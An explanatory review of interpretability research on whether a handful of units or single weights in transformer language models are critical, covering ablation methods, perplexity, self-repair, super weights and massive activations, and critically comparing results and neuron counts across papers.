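# Whether a few hidden units can carry a neural network's function, and what follows for training cost and robustness

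## What it means for a few units to carry a network's function

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple steps, mostly multiplications and additions. Its behaviour depends on numbers adjusted during training. A language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Large language models have billions of learned numbers, and two kinds of experiment bear on how evenly the work is spread over them. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, made a model with 72 billion learned numbers collapse by switching off three internal units. Other researchers delete half or more of a network's learned numbers and find that it still works. These results can both be true because the first experiment tests whether a model needs particular units, while the second tests how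 many learned numbers a network can lose.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the version in Meta's Llama models, whose design later open models such as Qwen and Mistral largely follow. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and no layer replaces it. Each one computes something from the current vector and adds the result:

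new state = old state + F(rescaled old state)

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the now standard view of a transformer as a collection of parts that all take their input from the sum and add their output to it. Whatever an early layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a part near the start can directly affect a part near the end. The rescaling before each computation brings the whole vector to a standard length, so one enormous entry makes all the others smaller.

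Every layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. Attention carries information between tokens. For each token, it computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of that token and each earlier one, which gives one score per token. It then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own matrices, and a final matrix combines their results.

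The feed-forward block works on each token separately. Its commonest form today, according to *Prox* (2026), is SwiGLU, which has three matrices. The up projection and the gate projection each turn the state h into a longer vector, typically three or four times as long. The block multiplies these two vectors entry by entry, and the down projection brings the product back to the original length:

output = W_down · ( SiLU(W_gate · h) × (W_up · h) )

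SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero. If the gate gives 3 at some position and the up projection gives 2, the product is about 5.7. If the gate gives −5, the product is about −0.07, and that position contributes almost nothing for this token.

A weight, or parameter, is one learned number in one of the network's matrices, and it stays the same for every input once training ends. A channel is a fixed position in one of the network's vectors, such as the 700th entry of the residual stream. A unit, or neuron, is a channel treated as a working part of the network, such as one output of a weight matrix. Its activation is the number it holds for a given token. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 channels, removing one unit from the middle of a feed-forward block removes 12,288 weights, 4,096 from each of the block's three matrices.

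Papers differ in what they count as a neuron. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count only the entries that go into the down projection, and find between 229,376 and 350,208 of them in models of two to four billion parameters. Qin and colleagues report over 1.1 billion neurons in their 72-billion-parameter model. That model is some 18 times larger than the largest of Li and Subramani's, but its reported neuron count is over 3,000 times higher, so the two papers cannot be counting the same thing. A proportion such as "three out of a billion" is therefore less reliable than the count of three, because it also depends on how the total was counted.

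### Necessary, sufficient, enough to train

The statement that a few units carry a network's function can mean three things. The units may be necessary, meaning that the network loses the function when they are removed. They may be sufficient, meaning that the network keeps the function when all other units are removed. Or training only their weights may be enough to match the performance of training the whole network. In this third case, the other units may be either frozen or removed, and the two options require very different amounts of computing resources. The whole network trivially meets all three conditions, so the claims are informative only for small sets of units.

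In a toy network of 101 units, 100 respond to the input with a 1 or a 0, and the network adds up their outputs. The remaining unit outputs 1 whatever the input, and the network multiplies the sum by it. On input A, 60 of the 100 units output 1, so the network outputs 60. On input B, 20 of them do, so it outputs 20.

Setting the constant unit to zero makes the output 0 for every input, including A and B. Setting any one of the other hundred units to zero lowers the output by at most 1. A researcher who ranks units by the damage their removal does will therefore put the constant unit first by a wide margin. But keeping the constant unit and setting the other hundred to zero also makes the output 1 × 0 = 0 for every input, so the constant unit is necessary but cannot compute the function alone.

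Training the constant unit alone does little better. Suppose the task is to produce 20 for A and 60 for B. If the hundred units are frozen, the output for A stays three times the output for B whatever value the constant unit takes. A value of 1/3 gives the correct 20 for A but only 6.7 for B. Adjusting the constant is enough, however, if the hundred units already produce outputs in the right proportion and only the scale is off. This exception matters for fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model). Successfully adjusting a few units in a trained network is therefore weak evidence about training a network from scratch.

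The example is artificial but plausible, because the gate in a feed-forward block multiplies other values and the rescaling step divides all channels by a common length.

A unit can also be sufficient for a function without being necessary. If two units do the same job and either is enough, removing one changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare this to an OR gate and give a real example, backup attention heads, which contribute little until a researcher disables another head. In one study they cite, the backup then compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Removing units one at a time makes it look as if no particular unit carries such a function.

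Removing any large enough group of units does some harm, so harm alone doesn't show that the network's function depends on that group in particular. Li and Subramani correct for this by also removing a random set of units of the same size and type. They measure a group's necessity as the accuracy lost beyond what the random removal causes, divided by the intact model's accuracy.

### Measuring the damage with perplexity

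Most of these experiments report damage as perplexity. The experimenter runs the model over a real text of T tokens, notes the probability P that it gave to each token that actually came next, and computes

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log P )

which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. Suppose the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. The model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Perfect prediction gives 1.

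Perplexity is very sensitive to confident mistakes. If the probability of the last token falls from 1/8 to 1/8,000, the perplexity of the three tokens rises from 4 to 40, even though the other two predictions have not changed. A model that assigns equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 has a perplexity of 100,000. Perplexities in the millions, which are common after critical units are removed, therefore mean that the damaged model does worse than guessing uniformly, because it puts nearly all its probability on wrong tokens. Beyond that point, a higher perplexity indicates little about how much more ability the model has lost.

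### Switching a unit off

Researchers ablate, or switch off, a unit by running the network as usual but overwriting the unit's activation. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero, mean ablation with the unit's average over a collection of texts, and activation patching with the unit's value on a different input. For example, to find where a model handles a landmark, a researcher runs it on "The Louvre is in" and stores the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing some of the new activations with the stored ones, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris.

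The measured importance of the toy network's constant unit depends on which value replaces its output. Replacing it with zero stops the network from working, so by that test it is the most important unit in the network. Mean ablation and patching make it appear irrelevant because the unit always outputs 1, and both methods replace that output with the same value.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) examines a handful of extremely large activations. Setting them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, at the point where they first appear, drove perplexity on Wikipedia text to infinity. Setting them to their mean values left perplexity at 5.47, which is normal for a working model. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeats both tests on a wider range of models and takes unchanged perplexity under the mean as a sign that the values are constants that do not depend on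 the input. In such a case, the zero test detects the network's dependence on the presence of a fixed number.

Setting activations to zero can also disrupt a network far more than other large changes. Qin and colleagues took the units they had identified as critical in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and multiplied their activations by various factors. Perplexity was 5.54 with the activations unchanged, 6.09 when they were halved, and 3.85 million when they were set to zero. Reversing their sign, arguably a more drastic change, raised perplexity only to 25.81.

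Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show the same dependence in a tiny transformer whose algorithm they know exactly because a compiler wrote its weights. It computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The connection is dispensable under patching, which replaces the positions with identical ones, but essential under zero ablation, which removes them. Mean ablation and patching remove what varies across the chosen texts and keep what is constant, so the choice of method partly determines which task the experimenter is testing.

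Overwriting an activation deletes information, but it may also insert a misleading value that disrupts later layers. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, isolate the effect of deletion by searching for the constant replacement value that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using a task in which it picks the right name to finish a sentence. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component, most of the harm from zero ablation came from the inserted value rather than the lost information. Their components were whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks on a single task, and the proportions for single units may differ.

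Zero ablation biases the search for small sets of units that carry a network's function. It makes small necessary sets easier to find because the inserted zeros do harm of their own, but it makes small sufficient sets harder to find because the experimenter zeroes everything outside the set. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports the second effect, finding that the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well when zeros were used.

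Mean ablation has defects too, because a unit's mean can be a value it never takes. For example, a unit that always outputs either −1 or +1 has a mean of 0. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the objection that zeros and means both push a network too far from any state that real inputs produce, which is the argument for using patching instead. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) accepts much of this criticism but still uses the mean, after finding that even part of a stricter test was much harder to satisfy.

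What a patching result shows also depends on the direction of the patch. Writing activations from an altered prompt into a normal run tests which units are necessary to maintain a behaviour, while writing normal activations into an altered run tests which are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. In their invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head brings "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring that one neuron restores the answer, but only because its stored value already reflects what the earlier parts computed. Showing that a unit is sufficient to restore a behaviour is therefore much weaker than showing that it is sufficient with the rest of the network removed.

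### A fixed set or a changing one

Only a few units may be strongly active on any one token, and a different few on the next. This is called activation sparsity. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a large share of zero or near-zero values, in patterns that depend on the input. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) measures it in a feed-forward block as 1 − k/n, where n is the number of units and k is the number that stay active for a given token.

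A network can activate a small fraction of its units on each input and still use a large fraction of them across many inputs. Suppose it has 10,000 units and each token activates 1,000, a sparsity of 90%. If each token activated a random 1,000, only about 50 units would stay inactive across fifty tokens. Real activation patterns are not random, so the true coverage is lower.

Experiments support the distinction between units that matter for one input and units that matter across inputs. On LLaMA3-8B, *ExpertWeaver* (2026) kept the half of the feed-forward units with the strongest gate values for each token, and this outperformed pruning methods that permanently delete half the weights. For each example of a task, Li and Subramani selected the 10% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer. A median of only about 4% of these neurons were among those selected in at least half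 of the examples.

### Cost and fragility

Showing that a small set of units is necessary gives no reason to think that training could take less compute, as the constant unit shows. A small sufficient set might reduce training compute if someone can identify it before the full training run and it learns as well without the rest of the network. Activation sparsity can reduce the arithmetic for each token, but if every unit is active on some tokens, every weight still has to be stored and trained.

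A network is easier to break if it depends on a small set of necessary units, because a memory fault or an intruder need only reach those units, whether or not they compute anything interesting. The zero test is therefore informative about how easily a network breaks, even when the inserted zero causes most of the damage. A small necessary set is not enough to make it easy to alter a network so that it still works but behaves differently. That requires a few weights that can be adjusted to change one behaviour without affecting the others.

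## Removing a few units or weights and seeing what fails

Early experiments of this kind used image classifiers. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues removed one unit at a time by clamping it to a fixed value, then measured how much accuracy the network lost. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, they treated all the outputs of one filter as a unit. They also removed larger and larger sets of units and plotted accuracy against the number removed. A steep drop means the network relies on few units. As *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) recounts, removing units that respond mainly to one class of image did no more harm to overall accuracy than removing other units.

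Language models complicate these experiments because the remaining parts can compensate for what was removed, an effect researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed single attention layers from a model while it was recalling facts, and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so encourages a network to develop spares. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda extended the measurement to individual attention heads, over the full range of pretraining text. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was imperfect and noisy, and its size varied from head to head.

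Some of this compensation comes from reduced erasure rather than from backup components. Some feed-forward neurons normally erase part of what earlier components wrote into the residual stream. When an experimenter removes the earlier component, these neurons have less to erase, which offsets some of the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes a similar mixture in the circuit that GPT-2-small uses to pick the correct name. Removing the main heads activates a backup head, but it also weakens other heads that were lowering the correct name's score.

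Because of self-repair, experimenters have to remove units in groups to find out which ones a model depends on. There are about 4 × 10²² ways to choose four units from a million, so any practical search needs a way to guess which units to try first.

### Between three and 45 units

Qin and colleagues make that guess by adding noise to the input. They take a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, turn it into input vectors x, and run the model on x and on 100 noisy copies of it. Each unit s gets a score:

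importance(s) = average of | activation of s on x − activation of s on (x + 5ε) |

Here ε is random Gaussian noise, drawn separately for each copy. They then zero the top-ranked unit, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, stopping once perplexity has risen tenfold. Because the score is an absolute change, a unit with activations in the hundreds will outrank one with activations near 1, even if the noise changes both by the same percentage. However, ranking by activation size alone worked much worse. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, zeroing up to 1,000 of the most active units raised perplexity only modestly, and so did zeroing up to 1,000 units with the largest gradients.

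The search succeeded in all 21 models that Qin and colleagues tried, which had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The smallest sets had three units and the largest had 45. The median was five, and 15 of the 21 models needed ten or fewer. There is no clear trend with size, as the Qwen2.5 models in this selection show:

| Model | Units set to zero | Perplexity before (WikiText-103) | Perplexity after |
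|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 3 | 18.18 | 1.76 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |

Removing the three units from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct raises its perplexity about 2,200-fold, a little over three orders of magnitude. When Qin and colleagues then asked the model for the capital of France, it produced a jumble of symbols and stray characters. The paper's abstract says that a 72-billion-parameter model can collapse "with perplexity increasing by up to 20 orders of magnitude", but that figure comes from Gemma-7B, a model a tenth of the size.

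The amount of damage counted as "collapse" varies widely between models. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct only just meets the tenfold rule on WikiText-103, and it falls short on C4, a collection of web text, where its perplexity rises from 10.98 to 94. When Qin and colleagues required a hundredfold rise, they found no set of units that caused one among this model's 1,000 top-ranked units. Removing Gemma-7B's three units raises perplexity by at least 20 orders of magnitude.

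Most of the critical units are in down projections, and they cluster in the first and last layers. For comparison, Qin and colleagues zeroed other units in three small models. Perplexity was between 43 and 498 after they zeroed the 1,000 top-ranked units in the up and gate projections, and between 15 and 109 after they zeroed the top 1,000 attention units. Zeroing three or four critical units in the same models brought it to between 390,000 and 1.7 million.

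Removing units at random did far less harm on average, but the harm varied widely between draws. Over 100 draws of 1,000 random up-projection units in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the mean perplexity was 113 and the standard deviation 191, compared with a perplexity of 18 for the intact model. Because perplexity is unlikely to fall much below 18, a spread that wide means that most draws did little harm and a few did a great deal.

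The critical units hardly depend on the text used to find them. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, sixteen passages in five languages all led to the same three units. The same units also remain critical after further training. Qin and colleagues found seven critical units in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then zeroed the units at the same positions in Meta-Llama-3-70B, an older base model without the later training. Its perplexity rose from 4.35 to 33 million. This suggests that models come to depend on these units during pretraining, the first phase, in which they learn to predict text.

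They also repeated the test in three small models at 16-, 32- and 64-bit precision, got almost identical results, and concluded that the units are not merely "scale outliers". The test rules out rounding errors as the cause, but it doesn't show that the units' activations are of ordinary size, because higher precision doesn't make a huge activation smaller.

Weakening the units causes severe damage only past a threshold. Halving the activations of the seven units in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct barely affected the model, but cutting them to 30% of their normal values raised perplexity to 2,194. Making them five times larger raised it to 1,296. The fivefold increase did much less damage to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, raising perplexity from 7.97 to 12.50, but that model broke in the same way at 30%.

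### Necessary together, dispensable one by one

Qin and colleagues zeroed every combination of the four critical units in two of the models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each range below covers all combinations with the same number of units.

| Critical units removed | Perplexity, 1B model | Perplexity, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
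| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

The models fail when all four neurons are removed but keep working, with some loss, as long as any one remains. This suggests that the neurons act as backups for one another. Qin and colleagues instead interpret the result as a tightly coupled circuit in which each neuron depends on inputs from the others. In such a circuit, however, removing any one neuron would disable the whole group.

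A set may include units that contribute nothing to the collapse, because the search adds units in order of rank and never removes one. The test of all combinations rules this out for the two Llama models, but Qin and colleagues report no such test for the 45 units in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so the true number of critical units there could be much smaller.

### Units that are active on every task

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, start from the idea that a unit that matters for every task should be strongly active on every task. They give a model four prompts, one each on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a task in another language, and record every unit's average absolute activation while the model writes its answers. Within each weight matrix, they select the most active fraction of units for each prompt and keep only those selected for all four.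 They rank these units, set a growing share of them to zero, and call the resulting critical set "keystone neurons".

The sets range from 22 units in Llama-3.2-1B to 11,483 in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks. According to Ji and colleagues, the sets make up between 0.002% and 0.24% of all units. To see whether the choice of prompts mattered, they repeated the selection with five groups of prompts that had no questions in common. For each pair of resulting sets, they divided the number of units in both by the number in at least one. This overlap averaged between 74% and 97%, depending on the model. The selection was therefore fairly stable when the questions changed, but every group covered the same four kinds of task, so other kinds might select different units.

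Zeroing the keystone neurons reduced accuracy to exactly 0 in all 19 models on all four benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), MATH500 (competition mathematics), MGSM (arithmetic word problems in several languages) and EvalPlus (programming). Removing the same number of random units usually had little effect. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, MMLU accuracy fell from 71.3% to 70.6%. But random removal sometimes did more harm, especially in mathematics. In Qwen3-8B, removing 126 random units cut MATH500 accuracy from 94.2% to 63.8%.

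Ji and colleagues added several stricter controls on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose keystone set has 90 units. Removing 90 random units from a single type of matrix had a limited effect. Removing the units with the largest weights lowered MATH500 accuracy from 49.6% to 29.5%, but left MMLU at 67.6%. They had to remove 144,064 random units to bring all four scores to zero, 1,600 times as many as in the keystone set.

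In another control, they replaced each keystone neuron with a random neuron from the same layer and matrix. Accuracy was again zero, and C4 perplexity rose to about 3,650, seven times the 522 that zeroing produced. This suggests that zeroing alone doesn't explain the collapse. But the control doesn't isolate the effect of losing the original neuron's function, because the substitute adds an active but wrong signal. Replacing the activations with their average values also gave zero accuracy.

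Ji and colleagues also multiplied the keystone neurons' outputs by a range of factors in two Qwen2.5 models. The models' combined benchmark score fell steeply as the factor moved above or below 1, but changed much more gradually when random units were scaled instead. The units that Qin and colleagues found seem less sensitive to scaling, because halving them had little effect. Part of that difference may come from the measure, since Qin's test used perplexity and Ji's used accuracy.

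### Zero accuracy at almost normal perplexity

In Ji and colleagues' strangest result, zeroing Qwen3-8B's 126 keystone neurons cut MMLU accuracy from 82.1% to 0 but raised C4 perplexity only from 15.74 to 19.53. By that second measure, the model still predicted text quite well. Loss of knowledge alone wouldn't explain an MMLU score of 0, because guessing among the four options would get about 25%.

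A score of zero therefore suggests that the damaged model gave no answer that the scoring could accept. The example MMLU prompts in the paper require an answer "strictly in this single line format", so a model that rambled, repeated itself or never reached that line would fail even if it could still work out the answer. Ji and colleagues do not explain the zeros. Qin and colleagues, who also report zeros on seven benchmarks, describe their scoring in detail. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, they accept only the exact form "The answer is (X)", and on several tests they also filter out highly repetitive output before scoring. Their damaged Llama model answered simple questions with rows of backslashes, so it could not have scored anything.

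The two measurements also test different abilities. In a perplexity test, the model predicts each token from the real text before it, so a mistake has no effect on later predictions. When the model writes an answer, it must continue from its own mistakes. If the damage caused an unrecoverable error at 2% of steps, average predictions would change little, but the chance of writing 300 tokens without such an error would be 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%.

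In other results from the same paper, accuracy fell much faster than perplexity rose. Removing the units with the largest weights from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised C4 perplexity only from 12.42 to 14.55, but cut MATH500 accuracy from 74.8% to 10.8%. Accuracy on MMLU, where answers need little working, dropped from 75.7% to 45.2%. Accumulating errors would produce this pattern, but they can hardly explain a score of exactly zero on short multiple-choice answers. The keystone neurons may matter more when a model responds to instructions than when it processes ordinary web text, since Ji and colleagues selected them because they were active while the model answered prompts. Measuring perplexity on question-and-answer transcripts would help to test this.

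A different scoring method gives a very different picture of a damaged model. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) compute the model's perplexity on each answer option and take the lowest as its choice, instead of asking it to write an answer. After they zeroed two weights in OLMo-7B, its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but it still chose the right answer to 60.5% of the four-option science questions in ARC-Easy, compared with 73.3% before. This is well above chance despite the very high perplexity, whereas another model with nearly normal perplexity scored zero, largely because the researchers collected the answers differently. The zeros in Ji's and Qin's papers show that the models can no longer give usable answers, but they are not evidence that the knowledge behind those answers is gone.

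Qin's score on HumanEval, a programming test, is the share of responses that contain something recognisable as code, whether or not it works. Their MGSM score counts responses that show signs of mathematical writing, such as operators or the word "therefore", so the 95.9% for the intact Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is not the share of problems it solved.

### Single weights

One unit of a down projection involves thousands of weights. In 2024 Yu and colleagues, in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing a single weight could be enough to ruin a model. They call such a weight a super weight, and they found them by tracing unusually large activations back to their source. Each output of a down projection is a weighted sum of its inputs:

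output i = Σ W(i, j) × input j

If one input j and one output i are both very large, the weight W(i, j) that connects them is the likely cause of the large output. A single run of the model is enough to look for such pairs, without searching through combinations.

Subramanian and colleagues tested how much these positions depend on the text. They ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and recorded which weight positions in the down projections produced the largest spikes. Nine positions appeared for every passage, while the next most frequent appeared for only 63%.

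They then zeroed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models:

| Model | Weights set to zero | WikiText-2 perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinity | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinity | 80.8% → 25.1% |

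This confirms the original finding. It also contradicts Qin and colleagues' claim that removing weights, as Yu did, only reduces accuracy, while removing units, as they did, destroys language ability altogether. Removing just one of Mistral-7B's seven billion weights raises perplexity to infinity and reduces accuracy to chance.

Subramanian and colleagues tested five more models: Gemma-2-9B-it, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and three from the Llama family (3.2-1B, 3.2-3B and 3.1-8B-Instruct). Zeroing the two largest weights in each model's down projections did not noticeably change perplexity or accuracy. They conclude in their abstract that the damage from removing super weights "does not universally apply to all LLMs".

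The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because the two groups differ in more than the models. The weights came from tracing activation spikes in the first five models and from ranking weights by size in the other five. If ranking by size picks the wrong weights, removing them will do nothing even in a model that has super weights. Direct evidence that size is a poor guide comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, where the largest weights are larger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83) but removing them was harmless. The experiment may also have removed too few weights. Phi-3-mini's list has six weights and Llama-3-8B's has three, and in Qin's experiment, removing the Llama-3.2 units did serious damage only when all four were removed.

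Qin and colleagues' results make it unlikely that all these models are free of such dependence. Removing eleven critical units from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct raised its perplexity from 12.37 to 401, and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B collapsed completely. A model with a critical unit need not have a critical weight, since the unit's effect could be spread over many of its weights. Tracing activation spikes in the five models would settle whether they have critical weights with little compute, but Subramanian and colleagues did not do this. In the appendix they make the narrower claim that the phenomenon does not apply to all models "via magnitude-based identification", which their experiment does show.

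### Images and grammar

Models that take images as well as text usually attach a vision component to a language model. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) examines which of the two is more fragile by progressively removing neurons from two such models, each with about seven billion parameters. Removing as few as four neurons made LLaVA-1.5 collapse, but InstructBLIP collapsed only after a few thousand were removed. The critical neurons were again mostly in the down projections of the language model. In both models, the wording of the output deteriorated before the output failed suddenly and completely.

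Removing neurons from the vision components made the model describe the wrong things in fluent language, whereas removing the critical neurons in the language model ruined both fluency and accuracy. The study used the CLIP score, which comes from a separate model that compares images with text, to measure how well descriptions fitted the image. For pictures of dogs, the researchers had to remove 20,000 of the vision encoder's 239,616 neurons, or 8%, to lower this score by 31%, and perplexity rose only from 1.75 to 3.55. Removing 70 of the 9,216 neurons in the Q-Former, a smaller part that connects vision to language, had a similar effect. The difference between four neurons and a few thousand, in two models of similar size, is a reason not to treat the smallest number as typical.

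AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, searched 18 language models for units that specialise in language. They adapted a test that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas, comparing each unit's activity on sentences with its activity on lists of non-words, and picked the units that responded much more to sentences. Removing the top 1% caused large losses in next-word prediction and on language benchmarks, while removing random units had no comparable effect. The same approach found specialised units for reasoning and social understanding in some models but not in others.

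Removing 1% of the units in a model with 1.2 million means removing some 12,000, far more than Qin and colleagues needed to remove. According to *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), the results could simply come from removing outlier neurons. A unit with extreme activations can easily show a large difference between sentences and non-words, whatever its function. If the chosen 1% includes a few such units, zeroing them could harm the model in general, including its language ability. Removing a random 1% would be a poor control because it may miss the outliers. A better test would be to remove only the outliers, or to keep them and remove the rest of the 1%.

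The effect of removing 1% of a model's units depends greatly on which units are removed. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selects units by their response to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, then tests whether the models still prefer correct sentences to incorrect ones without those units. Removing the top 1% for a phenomenon reduced performance on it by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for a random 1%. This is clear evidence that the selected units contribute to grammar, but the models kept most of their ability even after losing thousands of them. Removing just three or four units of another kind can make a model incoherent.

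### How many units there are to choose from

Papers' neuron counts can differ by a factor of about 180, even for models of the same size. Qin and colleagues report that the five critical units in Llama-3-8B-Instruct make up 2.21 × 10⁻⁸ of its neurons, which implies a total of about 226 million. Ji and colleagues count 1,245,184 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same dimensions.

Ji's figure can be reconstructed from the model's dimensions. Divided over 32 layers, it comes to 38,912 units per layer, which is the sum of 14,336 each for the up and down projections, 4,096 each for the query and output matrices of the attention block, and 1,024 each for the key and value matrices. Qin's total cannot be explained this way. The seven matrices in each layer have 43,008 outputs in total, so the whole model has fewer than 1.4 million, and Qin and colleagues do not explain how they arrive at more than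 160 times as many. Their presentation slides add to the confusion by describing 10⁻⁸ as a share of parameters.

For the same five units, the share can therefore be 2 in 100 million by Qin's count or 4 in a million by Ji's. If we count weights instead, it is about 9 in a million, because each output of a down projection in this model uses 14,336 weights, and removing five outputs disables 71,680 of the model's eight billion. All three shares are small, but the largest is about 400 times the smallest.

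Ji's percentages are not fully consistent either. In the experiment with growing random sets, 144,064 units are listed as 10% of the total, which implies 1.44 million units, but elsewhere the paper gives the same model 1.25 million. The paper also lists the 42 keystone neurons of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as 0.0034% of the total, which would mean that this model has about as many units as the 8B model.

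The definition of a unit also affects what a search can find. In Ji's reconstructed total, the down projection contributes 14,336 units per layer, which is the number of its inputs. It has only 4,096 outputs, and the critical units in Qin's paper are apparently such outputs. Six models appear in both papers, and both papers measure perplexity on C4 after removing the units:

| Model | Units removed by Qin and colleagues | C4 perplexity after | Units removed by Ji and colleagues | C4 perplexity after |
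|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 3 | 1.08 million | 69 | 53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 1.41 million | 42 | 779 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 1,190 | 563 | 521 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10 | 76,100 | 1,077 | 18,824 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3 | 3,700 | 2,090 | 7,068 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3 | 255,000 | 126 | 20,981 |

In five of the six models, removing Ji's much larger set of units does less damage than removing Qin's. The test conditions were not identical, since the papers also report different perplexities for the intact models (21.15 against 11.83 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct), but that gap is small compared with the one after removal (779 against 1.41 million). If Ji's 42 units in that model had included all four of Qin's, perplexity should have risen far higher than it did. Both papers find that a small set of units can disable a model,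 but their sets are probably different.

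## What the critical units compute, and whether a network needs them

In most large language models, a few entries of the residual stream, called massive activations, reach values hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones. They are natural candidates for the units that Qin and colleagues found, because that search favours units whose activations can change by a large amount. Sun and colleagues report that, across models, massive activations appear only in the middle layers, in a few channels, and on a few tokens that usually include the first. These channels reach their large values together and in nearly fixed proportions.

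### A block that squares its input

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, or 64 blocks if attention and feed-forward blocks count separately. No token stands out until the fourth block, the feed-forward block of the second layer, adds a very large value to a few channels of certain tokens. The value then stays in the residual stream because later blocks typically add a hundred to a thousand times less to those channels. Block 62 cancels it by adding a value of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, which has 72 blocks, the value enters at block 14, and blocks 70 and 72 cancel it.

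A feed-forward block can produce such a value because it multiplies two numbers computed from the same input. Sun and colleagues found that for the affected tokens, SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged. Without SiLU, the output of the block in channel k is

output_k ≈ Σ_i W_down(k, i) × (g_i · h) × (u_i · h)

where h is the rescaled state of the token, and g_i and u_i are row i of the gate and up matrices. Every term contains h twice, so doubling h would quadruple the output. Linear algebra allows us to rewrite any such sum as a weighted sum of squares, λ₁(s₁ · h)² + λ₂(s₂ · h)² + …, where each s is a direction of length one. In ordinary channels, no single weight λ stands out. In the channels with massive activations, one λ is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, which leaves

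output_k ≈ λ (s · h)² = λ · d · cos²θ

Here d is the number of channels in the residual stream and θ is the angle between h and s. The last step holds because rescaling has already given h a length of √d. (The paper prints this step with √d and an unsquared cosine, which does not follow from the line before it.)

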